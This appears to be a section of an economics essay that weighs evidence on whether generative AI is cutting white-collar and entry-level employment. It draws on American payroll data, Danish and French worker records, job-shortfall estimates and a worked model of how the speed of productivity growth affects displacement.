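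Base pay hardly diverged, although ADP's figures leave out bonuses and commissions. Freelancers sell their work by the piece, as handloom weavers did, and their pay was affected sooner. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online labour platform on which writing jobs fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release.

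Employment growth also varied with how people used AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes data on whether users hand over whole tasks or ask for help with them. In occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The link weakened steadily with age. Where users mostly asked for help, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models replace knowledge people learn from books and courses, which is most of what a beginner has to offer, and make what people learn on the job more valuable.

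### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and firms that stop borrowing to expand also stop hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether this explained the weaker job growth among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, using firms they could follow from 2018. Employment of young workers grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed the gap to 17.8 points. The sensitivity measure mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect on office jobs. But the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, so interest rates are unlikely to be the main cause.

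Over-hiring during the pandemic is harder to rule out. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations barely changes the result, but exposed occupations of all kinds had boomed. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in them had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had returned exposed occupations to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues, 2026) documents this earlier decline. Over-hiring can explain it, but does not easily explain the further 17-point fall.

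Nobody in this debate measures offshoring well. ADP's records cover American payrolls, so a job moved abroad looks the same as one replaced by a machine. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can check for offshoring only indirectly, using occupations that can't be done from home and are therefore hard to move abroad, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Young workers in those occupations that were more exposed to AI also fell behind. But Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who used online professional profiles instead of payrolls, found that allowing for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. The payroll data can't separate the effects of AI and offshoring on programming jobs, where both are plausible.

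Adjusting for education weakens the ADP result most. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. In firms followed only since 2021, the gap falls to 6 points and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The pandemic may have damaged students' education, or demand for graduates may have fallen for some other reason. The adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, since formal schooling teaches much of what a language model can do. The fall in employment among non-graduates supports this last explanation. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, whose latest figures run to 2026, study the quarter of occupations whose exposure to AI grew most as the technology improved. The number of workers under 30 in these occupations fell by about 9 percent, and the number without a degree by about 15 percent.

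ADP's clients are also unusual employers. A large government survey shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources give very similar results for professional services, information and finance, but differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Some young people who did not get a job at a large company may therefore have found one in a school, hospital or government office. The 19 percent figure is good evidence about big private employers but not about the whole country.

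Studies of new graduates suggest the same. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among graduates most exposed to AI, partly because they went into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who want a job but have stopped looking. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who takes a worse-paid job is still employed.

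### Denmark, where researchers know who uses AI

American payroll records show which jobs AI could affect but not which firms use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark, including programmers, accountants, lawyers, clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after November 2022.

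Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than those who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but the gap was just as large before chatbots existed. The two groups' pay and hours have not diverged further since then, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The result is the same for daily users and for those who report saving more than an hour a day.

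An earlier version of Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that generative AI saved users an average of 3 percent of their working time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. When asked how they used that time, 85 percent of users mentioned other tasks, about 30 percent mentioned more work on the same task, and fewer than 10 percent mentioned extra breaks or leisure. Employers have so far received most of the saved time. Twentieth-century workers also took only a small part of their productivity gains as free time.

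Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers more than other workplaces. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect the firms using it most to hire the fewest of them.

Humlum and Vestergaard provide the best evidence against blaming AI for the fall in hiring. They compare workers within the same occupation, which removes the effects of interest rates, offshoring and anything else that affects every employer in that occupation. But this also removes any effect of AI that reaches all those employers, such as firms hiring less because they expect AI to do the work soon. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would detect such an effect, but cannot tell it apart from the other causes. The Danish data that Humlum and Vestergaard use also end in December 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

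French evidence from October 2026 looks similar. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, and that terminations also declined. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated how many white-collar jobs there would be if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the estimate is about 33.4 million. The actual number is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million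 jobs.

A fall of 700,000 in three and a half years is about 0.6 percent a year. If 3 percent of white-collar workers leave each year anyway, employers are still replacing four out of every five who leave. This fits the two organisations' conclusion that employment fell because employers hired fewer people.

The estimate depends heavily on where the old trend starts. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, extends the 2015–19 growth rate of 1.9 percent a year and finds a shortfall of about 3 million jobs. Levanon appears to count a somewhat wider set of industries, which also raises the figure.

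Neither number isolates the effect of AI. The November report warns that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may explain part of the gap, and a job that moved to India would also count as missing. The report's comparison of job advertisements is more specific to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged in the economy as a whole. The difference is modest, and earlier over-hiring in those industries could account for some of it.

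Few workers believe that AI has cost them a job. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI. The 3 percent amounts to fewer than 40 people, and it leaves out anyone who was never offered an interview because of AI.

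### The slowest link

AI reduces employment in an occupation only after a model can do the work, employers adopt the model and reorganise the work so that it needs fewer people, and workers leave without being replaced.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much office work is not well specified, so the estimate probably overstates how fast models are becoming able to do whole jobs.

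AI adoption is fast by historical standards. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share exceeds 60 percent in computing and publishing. Fewer than a quarter of American farms had a gasoline tractor in 1940, decades after such tractors went on sale. But buying a tractor was a commitment, while a firm can count as an AI user because a few employees write emails with a chatbot. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16 percent used it every day.

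There is much less sign of reorganisation. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and would double output per hour in about 33 years.

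Reorganising work is therefore the slowest step. Ordinary departures would let white-collar employment shrink about five times as fast as it is shrinking now, so they are not limiting the pace. In the Danish survey, about a quarter of the new tasks that AI had created consisted of fitting it into the workplace. Earlier machines needed similar work, as when the Lowell mill slowly adjusted to giving each weaver a third loom.

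New firms may avoid this delay. Cotton mills competed with cottage hand spinners from outside rather than reorganising their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite recent evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs. Their sample follows a fixed set of mostly large firms, so it would miss jobs lost to such competitors until the older firms began to shrink.

The low share of American income going to employees is weak evidence that AI's gains are already going to owners. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the decline began long before ChatGPT. Wages also lagged in the Engels' pause because output per worker was growing faster, and American productivity growth has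 not yet sped up.

### One occupation at two speeds

An example using the exit rate and the price elasticity of demand shows how much the pace of reorganisation matters. Suppose 3 percent of workers leave a 100-person occupation each year and prices fall in step with productivity. The table shows what happens if output per worker doubles in five years (15 percent a year) or in twenty (3.5 percent a year).

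| Elasticity of demand | Time for productivity to double | Jobs at the end | Original workers still there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 years | 71 | 86 | 15 people too many |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 71 | 54 | 17 places for newcomers |
| 1.5 | 5 years | 141 | 86 | 55 places for newcomers |
| 1.5 | 20 years | 141 | 54 | 87 places for newcomers |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the fast change forces out about one in six of the workers who would otherwise have stayed, even if the occupation hires nobody for five years. The slow change forces out no one, but it removes nearly two-thirds of the 46 places that would have opened to young people over twenty years in an occupation that stayed at 100 jobs.

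If productivity doubles over twenty years, no existing workers are forced out as long as the elasticity of demand is above about 0.12. If it doubles over five years, the elasticity must be above about 0.78. Elastic demand protects workers less if pay is only half of all costs and the other costs stay the same. An elasticity of 1.5 then leaves 77 of the original 100 jobs, and a five-year doubling forces out 9 of the 86 workers who would otherwise have remained.

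Two years after ChatGPT's release, Danish time savings were 3 percent, so no large group of office workers is yet near a five-year doubling. The calculation also treats all workers as equally easy to replace. In the ADP data, total employment in the exposed occupations is growing, but employment of young workers is falling because employers want fewer beginners for the same amount of work.

### Reasons to expect faster or longer-lasting displacement

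Manufacturers had to build a loom, tractor or cotton picker for every place that used one. A firm can rent AI by the month, and a better model reaches existing customers as soon as the developer releases it. In Danish workplaces where the employer had done nothing about chatbots, 41 percent of workers had used one. Data centres take time and money to build, but each one serves many firms in many industries.

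In a 2024 paper, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages can keep rising as long as there is always harder work left for people to do. They collapse if machines become able to do everything, and they can fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds the capital to employ them. Allen attributes the stagnation of British wages before 1840 partly to a shortage of capital. Korinek and Suh's account adds the possibility that wages never catch up, which would be unprecedented because no earlier machine could do every kind of work.

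A less extreme worry is that the kinds of jobs people moved into when farming mechanised are now disappearing. Many young women from Norway's dairy districts found work in offices and schools, and American farm children became clerks. Heck, in testimony to the US Senate's committee on health, education and labour, calls jobs such as secretary, bookkeeper and customer-service agent "gateway" jobs, because people in low-paid work use them to reach better-paid work. Half of the ten largest occupations that are highly exposed to AI are gateway jobs, and the government projects falling demand for every one of them.

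The McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change occupation over the next decade. It projects more new jobs than lost ones, but the growth is mostly in health care, construction and management. About 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential, and only one worker in seven could move with little or no retraining. A fifty-year-old office clerk who needs a nursing qualification is in much the same position as a weaver who couldn't spare the days to learn to make a new cloth.

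Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, argued in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that early industrial machines hurt many workers for decades because they replaced skills instead of making them more valuable, and that AI could do the same. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had walked back their predictions.

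Anthropic published three scenarios for American jobs in September 2026. The headline of *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gives four years for a loss of that size. If 3 percent of white-collar workers left each year and employers hired no one, 89 of every 100 workers would remain after four years, but there would be jobs for only 80. Among 32 million workers, about 2.7 million would be displaced. For this to happen, jobs would have to disappear about nine times as fast as they have since 2023.

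### Reasons to expect slower or milder displacement

American cotton mills hired for a century because people found new uses for cheap cloth, and the same might happen with cheap analysis or software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. Nobody knows the long-run elasticity of demand for most knowledge work, and it surely varies. A company needs one audit a year however cheap audits become, but it may have a long list of programs it could not afford to write. Even where demand is elastic, Bessen's argument holds only if people still do part of the job.

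Law and organisation also slow change. Only about 6 percent of Danish workers said their employer banned chatbots, mostly where data were sensitive or mistakes costly, as in financial advice and law. Chatbot users in Denmark were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support, but this was not true of occupations that require years of formal training, such as teaching and accountancy. These requirements protect people who already have the qualifications but keep out displaced workers who might have moved into those occupations, so they can make unemployment both rarer and longer.

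Most economists cite the creation of new kinds of work as the reason for optimism. David Autor, who measured how much of today's work has emerged since 1940, thinks generative AI can help people without long training do work that once needed an expert. The Danish records offer some support. The earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but these users were too few to raise average earnings and may have been unusually able or ambitious.

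At workplaces with an active chatbot policy, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks because of AI. Some of these tasks add nothing that a customer would pay for. Many teachers reported that their new task was detecting homework written by AI, and 10 percent of the teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because their students used one.

Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.07 percentage points over ten years. If he is right, few occupations will come close to doubling their productivity in five years. But his forecast is probably too low, because it relies on early estimates of what AI could do and how many tasks would be worth automating, and AI has improved quickly since then. Official productivity figures are so far consistent with his forecast.

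Forecasts from the other side have also gone wrong. Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, employment is higher. They estimated what machines might become able to do, which is only the first step toward job losses, and did not predict how many jobs would disappear.

Schneider and Vipond take a middle position, that technology creates more jobs than it destroys but leaves some workers behind. This position can hold even if AI is like earlier machines, but it depends on new work appearing in places and occupations that people can reach. In the United States since 2023, new jobs have appeared mainly outside the office, while the young people whom employers are no longer hiring for AI-exposed occupations have mostly trained for office work.
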